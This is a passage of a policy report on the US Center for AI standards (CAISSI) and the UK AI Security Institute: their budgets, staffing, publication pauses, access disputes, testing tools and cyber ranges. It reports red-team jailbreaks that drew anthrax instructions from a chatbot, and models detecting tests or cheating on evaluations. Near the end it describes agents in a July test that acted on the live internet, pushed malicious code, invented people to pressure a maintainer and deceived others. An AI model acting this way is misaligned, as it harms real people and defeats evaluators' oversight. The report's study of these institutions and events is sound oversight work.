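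President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 but kept the institute. That May, his administration was planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, with largely the same duties, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name that dropped the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

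FedScoop judged that the center's main role stayed more or less the same after the name change. The center would continue to evaluate models' capabilities and vulnerabilities. It stayed inside NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, according to slides from NIST (2025). It would still help industry develop voluntary standards and sign voluntary agreements with developers, according to a summary of the announcement by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. Lutnick said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it."

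Two of the duties in the announcement fit badly with testing because they make the center an advocate. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the center was to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Advocating for American companies abroad puts the center in an awkward position when it also measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, even if its measurements are sound.

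MacKenzie took a more favorable view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He argued that the center's core mission had continued because lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public supported it. That is a reasonable explanation of why the center survived, but such support may not last, and it did not settle what the center could publish.

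The second renaming followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". In US government documents, "super intelligence" or "SI" is now just the president's preferred term for AI, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, online since 2017, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, cites the executive order as the reason for NASA's change of vocabulary.

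The center had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by 16 October, when it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing.

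Document numbers changed too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026, presents a draft numbered AI 800-2, while the November draft on uplift is SP 2400-801. Foreign institutes that build on the center's methods now have the small nuisance of looking for them under three names and two numbering systems.

### Ten million dollars and an acting director

The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The center can do as much as it does because it uses other agencies' weapons expertise, free British testing software and developers' models. Congress sets most agency budgets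 one year at a time, which makes it hard to promise recruits a long career.

In April 2026, the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then, and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

Acting leaders were already common at NIST. The slides from June 2025 list acting heads of finance, the legal office, the standards office and one of the laboratories, among others. The vacancy at the center may therefore be partly due to a wider difficulty in filling posts, although that doesn't explain why a new director was dismissed within days.

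Technical work continued despite the turnover. The center published its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation and announced three new testing agreements in early May, weeks after the dismissal. But a body without a settled leader is probably weaker in disputes with other parts of government. The replacement director had held the job for at most about two months when the White House gave a central part of AI testing to other agencies.

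### What the center published, and when

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. The order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. These officials would also decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. As Budd's letter describes the order, the center was not among the bodies in charge.

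A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo, summarizing the story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would continue testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group tasks that the center was already doing.

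The center published work both before and after the instruction. The table lists some of its main publications alongside the two news reports.

| Date | What appeared | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Model assessment |
| December 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Model assessment |
| Early 2026 | Draft guide to automated benchmarks | Methods |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model assessment |
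| **9 June 2026** | **Wall Street Journal reports the instruction to pause** | **News** |
| July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Model assessment |
| 23 July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Model assessment |
| 16 October 2026 | Practices for handling incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| **8 November 2026** | **Associated Press reports that publication has stopped** | **News** |
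| 24 November 2026 | Draft guide to measuring uplift | Methods |

The Associated Press reported that the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and that Congress began asking why in August. This fits the record much better than the same story's broader statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad if read literally. The center had issued guidance three weeks before the story and published a draft on methods 16 days after it. As of 5 December, NIST's list of its AI news had no assessment of a named model after the one of Kimi K3 on 23 July. The list is incomplete, since it lacks the GLM-5.2 assessment, so it could also be missing a later report.

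Work from elsewhere in NIST can make the center look busier than it was. In August, NIST invited comments on a four-stage method for organizations that want to design their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). On 9 November, the day after the Associated Press story, NIST's cybersecurity program released a draft catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them (NIST, 2026). Neither document includes test results for a particular model.

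Nobody in the government has publicly explained the two July assessments. The pause may have ended by then, it may never have covered Chinese models, or it may have covered only reviews that depend on a developer's cooperation. One of the last two seems more likely, because every model assessment in the table is of an open-weight Chinese model and so reveals no American company's secrets. The findings also suited the administration, since they showed the Chinese models trailing American ones. Budd praised the center for making this public when he asked the White House to let it publish.

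On its main hacking test, the Kimi K3 assessment compared K3 with unnamed leading American models, which averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In May, the center had published scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by name. The omission would fit a new rule against publishing results for American models. But the GLM-5.2 assessment had named its American comparison models only two weeks earlier, so the British institute or the developers may instead have asked for the names to be left out.

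If the center is allowed to report only on foreign models, the public gets a skewed picture even when every report is accurate. Readers learn how easily Kimi K3 helps an attacker but don't learn this about the more capable American models that far more people in their country use.

### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. They did not say publicly which one. The White House answered questions about the center with a statement about the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump announced the Force on 4 October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The White House did not say in its statement that the center reports to the Force, although its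 response could give that impression.

Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued that weakened agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. Others expect the new arrangement to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

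Some evidence supports the critics' view. Cairncross, one of the officials behind the pause on reports, works in the White House. His office also handles the government's side of the freedom-of-information dispute over the voluntary testing framework. Around the end of October, it wrote to the Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit that had sued, to say it was withholding the key documents, according to The Information. In August, Tucker (2026) had already reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new testing process were confidential.

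A public list of a model's hacking abilities can help attackers, so an official who withholds it isn't necessarily protecting a company. No one has publicly shown that the White House changed a result, but outsiders couldn't detect it if it had.

There is less evidence for the optimists' view so far. In November, the center still had a $10 million budget and no permanent director. However, its October guidance with the NSA and CISA suggests that it still has a role alongside the security agencies. In September, the president asked AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but didn't say how the government would check on them. The center would be an obvious choice for that job. If it gets the job and the money to do it, the optimists will have been at least partly right.

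Reporting directly to the head of government is not in itself a sign of political interference. Ian Hogarth reported to the British prime minister when he ran the taskforce that became the UK institute, and this helped him move quickly. But ministers announced that arrangement. When a reporting line is informal, neither Congress nor the staff can tell an order from a suggestion, and no official has to sign the order.

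The center's position weakened further on 19 August 2026, when the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy, the internal rules meant to keep politics out of its research. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version drops a commitment to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, and leaves out independent review of methods. A second letter, from Senator Wyden's office (2026), lists NIST among the department's bodies that the public relies on for unbiased data. Both letters are mainly about the census and economic statistics, and neither cites a case of the new policy being used against the center. Still, such protections are fragile because a department can remove them by directive.

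### Legal basis, term of office and a duty to publish

A founding law would have made several of these changes harder. It could name the institute's tasks and host, so that a minister would need the legislature's consent to add lobbying for industry or move testing elsewhere. The law's details matter more than its existence. NIST has had a statute since 1901, but that statute doesn't mention the center and didn't protect it. A law can also become outdated quickly in this field, so it should define the institute's purpose and protect its independence, but leave the choice of tests to its staff.

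A director needs a fixed term, perhaps five years, and a rule that the government can dismiss them only for stated reasons. Such a rule might have prevented the dismissal in April 2026, or at least forced the government to explain it. It would not have stopped the successor from resigning. A law could name a deputy inside the institute who takes over automatically if the director resigns, so that the work doesn't fall to the head of a much larger agency. Several years of guaranteed funding would help a new director recruit, and would make it harder to punish the institute for an unwelcome finding by cutting its next budget.

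The duty to publish is probably the most valuable of these protections and the hardest to write. One precedent is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. An AI institute can't copy this exactly because some of its results would help people do harm. A workable rule would require the institute to report on every model within a set time after its release, using the same format for domestic and foreign models. The institute could withhold only the kinds of detail listed in the law, such as instructions for an attack, and would have to tell a legislative committee what it had withheld and who had asked it to.

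A duty to publish test results may lead some developers to stop lending the institute unreleased models, because a bad result would become public. The institute could reduce that risk by publishing only after a model's release and letting the developer correct factual errors first. To remove the risk, a government has to make access compulsory, which is easiest for the country where the developer is based.

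## The UK institute's staff, money, computing power and access to models

The United Kingdom does not require developers to give its institute access to their models, and Google DeepMind is the only leading developer with its headquarters there. The institute has nevertheless tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

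### Sixty million pounds a year

DSIT plans to give the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). These figures could change, because the department wants to be able to move money away from programs that disappoint. Still, the institute can start a three-year project with some confidence that it will be funded, which is harder for the US center because its budget is set annually.

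The institute's planned budget falls by 9% after the first year and then stays flat in cash terms. With inflation at 2%, it would lose about another 6% of its purchasing power by 2029–30. DSIT planned to spend more than twice as much on the National Measurement System, the British counterpart to NIST's older work.

The government changed course within a year. On 24 October 2026 it announced the package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The package included £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the money as additional. Neither outlet says over what period it will be spent. If the government spreads it over the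 four years of the existing plan, the institute's annual budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million. The mention of standards is new, since in 2024 the UK left that work to a separate hub.

(The New York Times had already put government backing at £360 million in May, before this announcement. The published allocations from 2025–26 to 2029–30 add up to only £306 million, so the newspaper's figure probably includes earlier spending.)

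### Who works there, and for how much

The institute now has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT, up from about 30 in spring 2024. They come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and include senior people formerly at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, the institute says on its website. The head of the red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a job in San Francisco.

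Adam Beaumont, formerly a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was the institute's interim director in May 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, whose names are on its letter to the prime minister.

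Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is a lot for a civil servant but very little for a top AI researcher. Many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty".

Pay depends more on what AI companies would offer than on seniority. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute was looking for a director and a chief research officer to lead it together. It advertised the research post at £230,000 to £240,000 (*Chief Research Officer*) and the director post at £100,000 to £162,500 (*Director AISI*). A non-technical post paid £54,415 (*Strategy Lead*). A government that insists on paying its managers more than its scientists would struggle to copy this pay structure.

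Salaries probably don't use up most of the budget. If 100 technical staff all earned the £145,000 maximum, their pay and the department's pension contributions of about 29% would cost about £19 million a year before payroll taxes, less than a third of £60 million. The rest has to cover other staff, computing power, contractors and research grants. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* shows that the institute has sought an outside partner for some of its testing of cyber and autonomous abilities. Its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 outside teams for research on keeping AI under control.

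Hiring from industry creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026, so he must have given up a large gain by selling. Few recruits will have as much to lose, but many will own shares in a company whose models they test.

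### Hiring in weeks instead of months

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, which takes time. AI companies often need only a week between a candidate's application and first day at work. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution.

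The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission normally does this only in exceptional cases. For the institute, it tried out "Class Approvals", which cover a type of job instead of a single person. The institute could hire a small number of people for each approved type, as long as it followed agreed rules, including several technical and behavioral interviews. The Commission monitored the results and allowed more exemptions as the institute's reporting improved. It has since extended the approach to other organizations. It also publishes the exemptions it approves for senior posts.

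The regulator reported this success itself and gave no figures for how many people the institute hired this way or how much time it saved. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also praises the institute for bringing top technical talent into government, but it cites the same account. The institute's growth from 30 to more than 100 technical staff in about two years is better evidence that it can hire.

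The exemptions don't remove every delay. All staff need security vetting. The chief research officer job was open to people of many nationalities but, according to the advert, candidates who don't meet the usual nationality rules may need extra approvals and wait longer to start.

### Computing power

The institute needs little hardware of its own to test a closed model, because the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers and the institute pays for the tokens. At list prices, one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost about $85 in 2026, or about $850 for a set of ten.

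These costs depend on how long the AI Security Institute lets a model work. In July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute found that raising the usual limit on AI agents' computing power changed their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. A new institute with little money may therefore run tests that make models look safer than they are.

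If the institute runs open-weight models itself, the largest ones need the kind of machine found in a national computing center. Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers access to publicly funded supercomputers. One of them, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, and the government has committed £1 billion to increasing the resource's capacity twentyfold. But the resource serves British research as a whole, so the £1 billion isn't part of the institute's budget.

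The institute also helps outside researchers get computing power. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it offered grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised much more, up to £200 million in credits and other support, but this goes to a new AI Biosecurity Lab. That avoids a conflict of interest, because an institute that relied on OpenAI's credits would find it awkward to publish unfavourable findings about OpenAI's models.

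### What developers give and what they get back

Under the voluntary agreements, developers let the institute test their models, sometimes before release. The institute looks for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and tells the developer what it finds. The developer then tries to fix the problems and reports back.

The New York Times watched part of this process in May 2026. Four members of the red team asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

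It is harder to establish how much safer the models became. The AI minister told Parliament in March that the institute's tests had identified a large number of vulnerabilities (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the institute helps companies find and fix such problems before their systems are widely used. Both statements come from the government that funds the institute, and its exchanges with developers are mostly private. If the red team still gets through every model's safeguards after three years of reporting problems, developers may have fixed individual weaknesses without making their models secure. But safeguards that take specialists six hours to get through are still a much higher barrier than safeguards that anyone can get through with a copied prompt.

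Developers don't tell the institute how they trained their models, so its researchers can see what a model does but have to guess why. This matters most if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a possibility the institute studies. Evaluators who knew what data the model was trained on would be more likely to notice this behaviour.

The institute decides case by case what to publish. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. It also shares findings with foreign partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since even The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that gave the anthrax recipe. Yet the institute has published results for named American models, including Mythos Preview, six days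 after Anthropic announced it. The public has recently learned more about what the leading American models can do from the UK institute than from the US center, which has published no assessment of an American model since officials reportedly told it to pause in June 2026.

### Why companies agree

Companies share their models with the institute partly because the tests are useful to them. Companies have their own red teams, but the institute has access to people from the intelligence agencies who know how real attackers work, and it doesn't charge for their time. Davies told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us."

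AI companies also gain credibility from the institute's testing. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in describing Mythos Preview as extraordinarily powerful, so its own claims were weak evidence. Security experts widely cited the institute's findings because they came from outside the company.

Personal connections helped the institute at the start. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many of its staff have worked at these companies. Google DeepMind has since signed a research agreement with the institute. Araujo and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies may cooperate because they expect tougher rules if they refuse.

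Of these reasons, the usefulness of the tests is probably the most durable, because the others depend on politics and personal connections. But it can't stop a developer's own government from interrupting access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access resumed only after 17 days.

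### Inspect, the testing software

The institute wrote its own evaluation software, Inspect, which puts questions to a model, records what it does and scores the results. It released Inspect as open source in May 2024.

An evaluation in Inspect is called a task. It has a dataset, in which each entry usually contains a question and the correct answer, and a solver, the procedure by which the model arrives at its answer. A simple solver sends the question once and accepts the reply. A more elaborate one lets the model run commands on a computer, read the results and try again. A scorer then compares the model's answer with the correct one.

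Researchers choose the model when they start the test rather than writing it into the task, so the same task can run unchanged on GPT-5.5 and then on GLM-5.2. This makes it much easier to compare models fairly.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can find a password hidden in a program. The dataset contains the program and the password. The solver puts the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can't damage anything, and lets it work until it answers or runs out of tokens. The scorer checks whether the password appears in the answer. If the model succeeds in three of five attempts, it scores 60% on this problem. The software logs every step, so the researcher can see whether the two failures came from a lack of skill, a refusal or a broken sandbox.

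Scoring is much harder when a question has no single right answer. If the question asks for a plan for a laboratory experiment, a second AI model may grade the answer against a list of criteria. This is cheap and fast, but the second model makes mistakes, so someone has to check a sample of its grades by hand.

Many others now use Inspect. Apollo Research, a British safety company, tried it for three months and then gave up its own software, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, has built its own platform on top of Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to the code. The institute chose which users to quote, but those users' decisions to stop maintaining rival software are fairly convincing evidence that Inspect is good.

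### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers with deliberately planted weaknesses. It tests whether a model can combine many skills over hours or days, as real attackers have to, whereas a hacking puzzle tests one skill at a time. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to work towards a goal, with each step depending on the ones before it.

The institute's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The full attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute usually gives a model ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, and records the average number of steps completed.

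Small weaknesses matter more in long chains of steps. If a model has the same chance of success, *p*, at every step and no second tries, its chance of finishing all 32 steps is *p*³². At *p* = 90% it finishes about 3% of the time, at 95% about 19%, and at 98% about 52%. Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so this formula shouldn't be used to predict a score. But it shows how a model that is only slightly more reliable than its predecessor can go from almost never completing an attack to completing it half the time.

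The ranges have no defenders, so completing one shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could do so against a defended target such as a bank.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

For a long time, models improved quickly but fairly steadily on the institute's cyber tests. The institute grades its shorter hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Models succeeded at about 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report.

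In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen since it began testing. The institute tested GPT-5.5 on 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on its cyber ranges. GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second, after Mythos Preview, to complete an end-to-end attack, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The New York Times reported that both models could finish the 32-step attack in far less than the 20 hours a skilled person would need.

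The Mythos Preview test is the best example of what early access can achieve. The public could not use the model, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's alarming description of it. Within a week they had a second assessment from the institute, which had tested earlier models on the same ranges and could say how big the jump was. The GPT-5.5 result then showed that the jump was not limited to one company.

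### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models reliably trail closed ones, defenders can use today's best closed models to see what attackers will soon be able to run without safeguards.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave its first public estimate of how much warning it has before open-weight models match the cyber capabilities of closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models and found that the two trailed by four to seven months. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

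The estimate rests on the cyber ranges and a set of 70 short tasks. Eighteen of the tasks were for people with technical experience but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
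| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline figure fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4 Pro. On the range, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks must therefore be longer than seven months. That is closer to the US center's estimate of eight months, although the US figure covered general ability and not just hacking. The US center agreed with the UK institute that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6.

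The institute regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The institute also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. It may have lacked the ability to carry out the next part of the attack, or it may have failed to keep to its plan. In the second case, an attacker who put better software around the model or had a human guide it could get much further.

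Other facts also suggest that the gap is, if anything, smaller than the estimate. The institute didn't try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. Safeguards had little effect. V4 Pro refused some tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse-engineering programs, but usually complied when the testers asked again. The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for each one with Opus 4.5.

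The institute warned against using the gap as a forecast, because its comparison covers a period before the big jump, which open-weight developers may take longer to repeat. If the gap of four to seven months held from April 2026, an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, had already completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

### What another country can copy, buy or fail to get

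Anyone can download much of the institute's technical work for free, including Inspect and a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The institute has also written about its methods since at least October 2024, when it published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

In June 2026 it added an engineering playbook, which explains how to build everything around the testing software. The playbook has five parts:

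- **Evaluate** covers writing tests that others can repeat and that work on models from different companies.
- **Isolate** is about running untrusted code safely, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- **Connect** covers the link to the companies that supply models, so that an institute can keep track of what its researchers send and spend.
- **Run** describes the computers, data and tools that a researcher uses every day.
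- **Scale** deals with running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

The playbook could save a new team months of work, since most teams build this kind of infrastructure from scratch and rarely write down how. The team would still need engineers to run it. The ready-made evaluations are mostly public benchmarks, which models may have seen in training. They are useful for learning how to run evaluations, but the results are a poor basis for telling a minister that a model is safe.

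Staff are the main expense for a country building such an institute. Twenty specialists on the UK institute's maximum salary for ordinary staff, with pensions, would cost about £3.7 million a year before payroll taxes. A country with lower salaries might pay less, but the best candidates can work anywhere. The country may also have to change its hiring rules, which costs almost nothing but can take longer than finding the money. Until the rules change, the money may go unspent while candidates take other jobs.

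Computing power can be cheap at first. If a team already has a cyber range like The Last Ones, it can run several closed models through it for a few thousand dollars, though building a range takes security experts a good deal of time. Computing costs grow as the team raises token limits, tests more models and starts hosting large open-weight ones.

Early access to models is the one resource an institute can't reliably buy. A developer has little reason to share an unreleased model with a team that can't tell it anything new, and each extra tester increases the risk of a leak. A new institute therefore needs its own specialty before it can expect access.

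Lack of early access is manageable for most models, because the institute can start testing on the day of release and loses only the chance to get problems fixed beforehand. But if a developer keeps a model from the public, as with Mythos Preview, an institute without access can't test it at all.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that even the UK institute should rely less on early access. They want it to help British testing companies grow, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and research neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They concede that helping companies grow would need a political decision to widen the institute's job, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. A new institute could start with this work, since none of it requires a developer's permission.

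## What went wrong for the UK institute in 2026

The UK institute lost early access to some new American models in September and October 2026. A few weeks earlier, AI agents had acted against real people during one of its tests. The White House caused the loss of access, and the institute could do little about it, but the testing incident resulted much more from the institute's own choices.

### Seventeen days, or at least a month

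In early September, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. This was the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only some American organizations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access.

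Politico reported a likely explanation on 24 September: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them (summarized in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, The Next Web). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was reportedly among the officials who had paused the US center's public reports. A senior official said the administration wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

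This reason has some merit. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American networks, giving more teams access before those flaws are repaired adds some risk. But that risk justifies a short delay with a deadline, and the request, as reported, had no deadline. The official also called the review "our policy with every new frontier model". The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, so either the policy was new or American reviewers had previously finished in time.

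Anthropic appears to have complied. According to Kelly, it held back a second model that month, when it launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day, but it declined to comment, so its response to the request is less clear. The institute published results for another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September, but it may have tested that model before the request or after the model's release.

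On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. Developers could again give the British early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story. The commonly cited 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, but Kelly had reported Anthropic's first refusal on 9 September, so the interruption lasted at least 32 days for that company's models.

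The White House's reversal only restored what the institute had in August, though Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it a big win for the UK. The institute gained no right to see a model, and the companies had complied with a request from Washington, not a law. Washington can also go further than a request. According to Bloomberg, it had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

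### The July testing incident

In late July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so these figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

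In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to deceive other people. One agent left public messages that agents in later runs found and used. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

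The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at full strength, so the agents could act online without breaking out of the sandbox, and none did break out. It had not limited what they could do online, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July. General security monitoring raised the alarm on Tuesday morning, after about three days of exposure. Staff then responded quickly, stopping every run within an hour.

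Mistakes in the test's design contributed to the agents' misbehavior. Some prompts misled the agent into believing it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute had not told them what they must not do online, because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions. It is still unclear whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

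The institute also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. Its own recent findings were reasons to reconsider. In April, AISI had described an agent that worked out, from inside a sandbox, which organization was testing it. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

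In its report, the institute dwells on its own mistakes, and GitHub, the website where the agent had submitted the code, confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules. This makes it hard to believe that the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, as some commentators suspected, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

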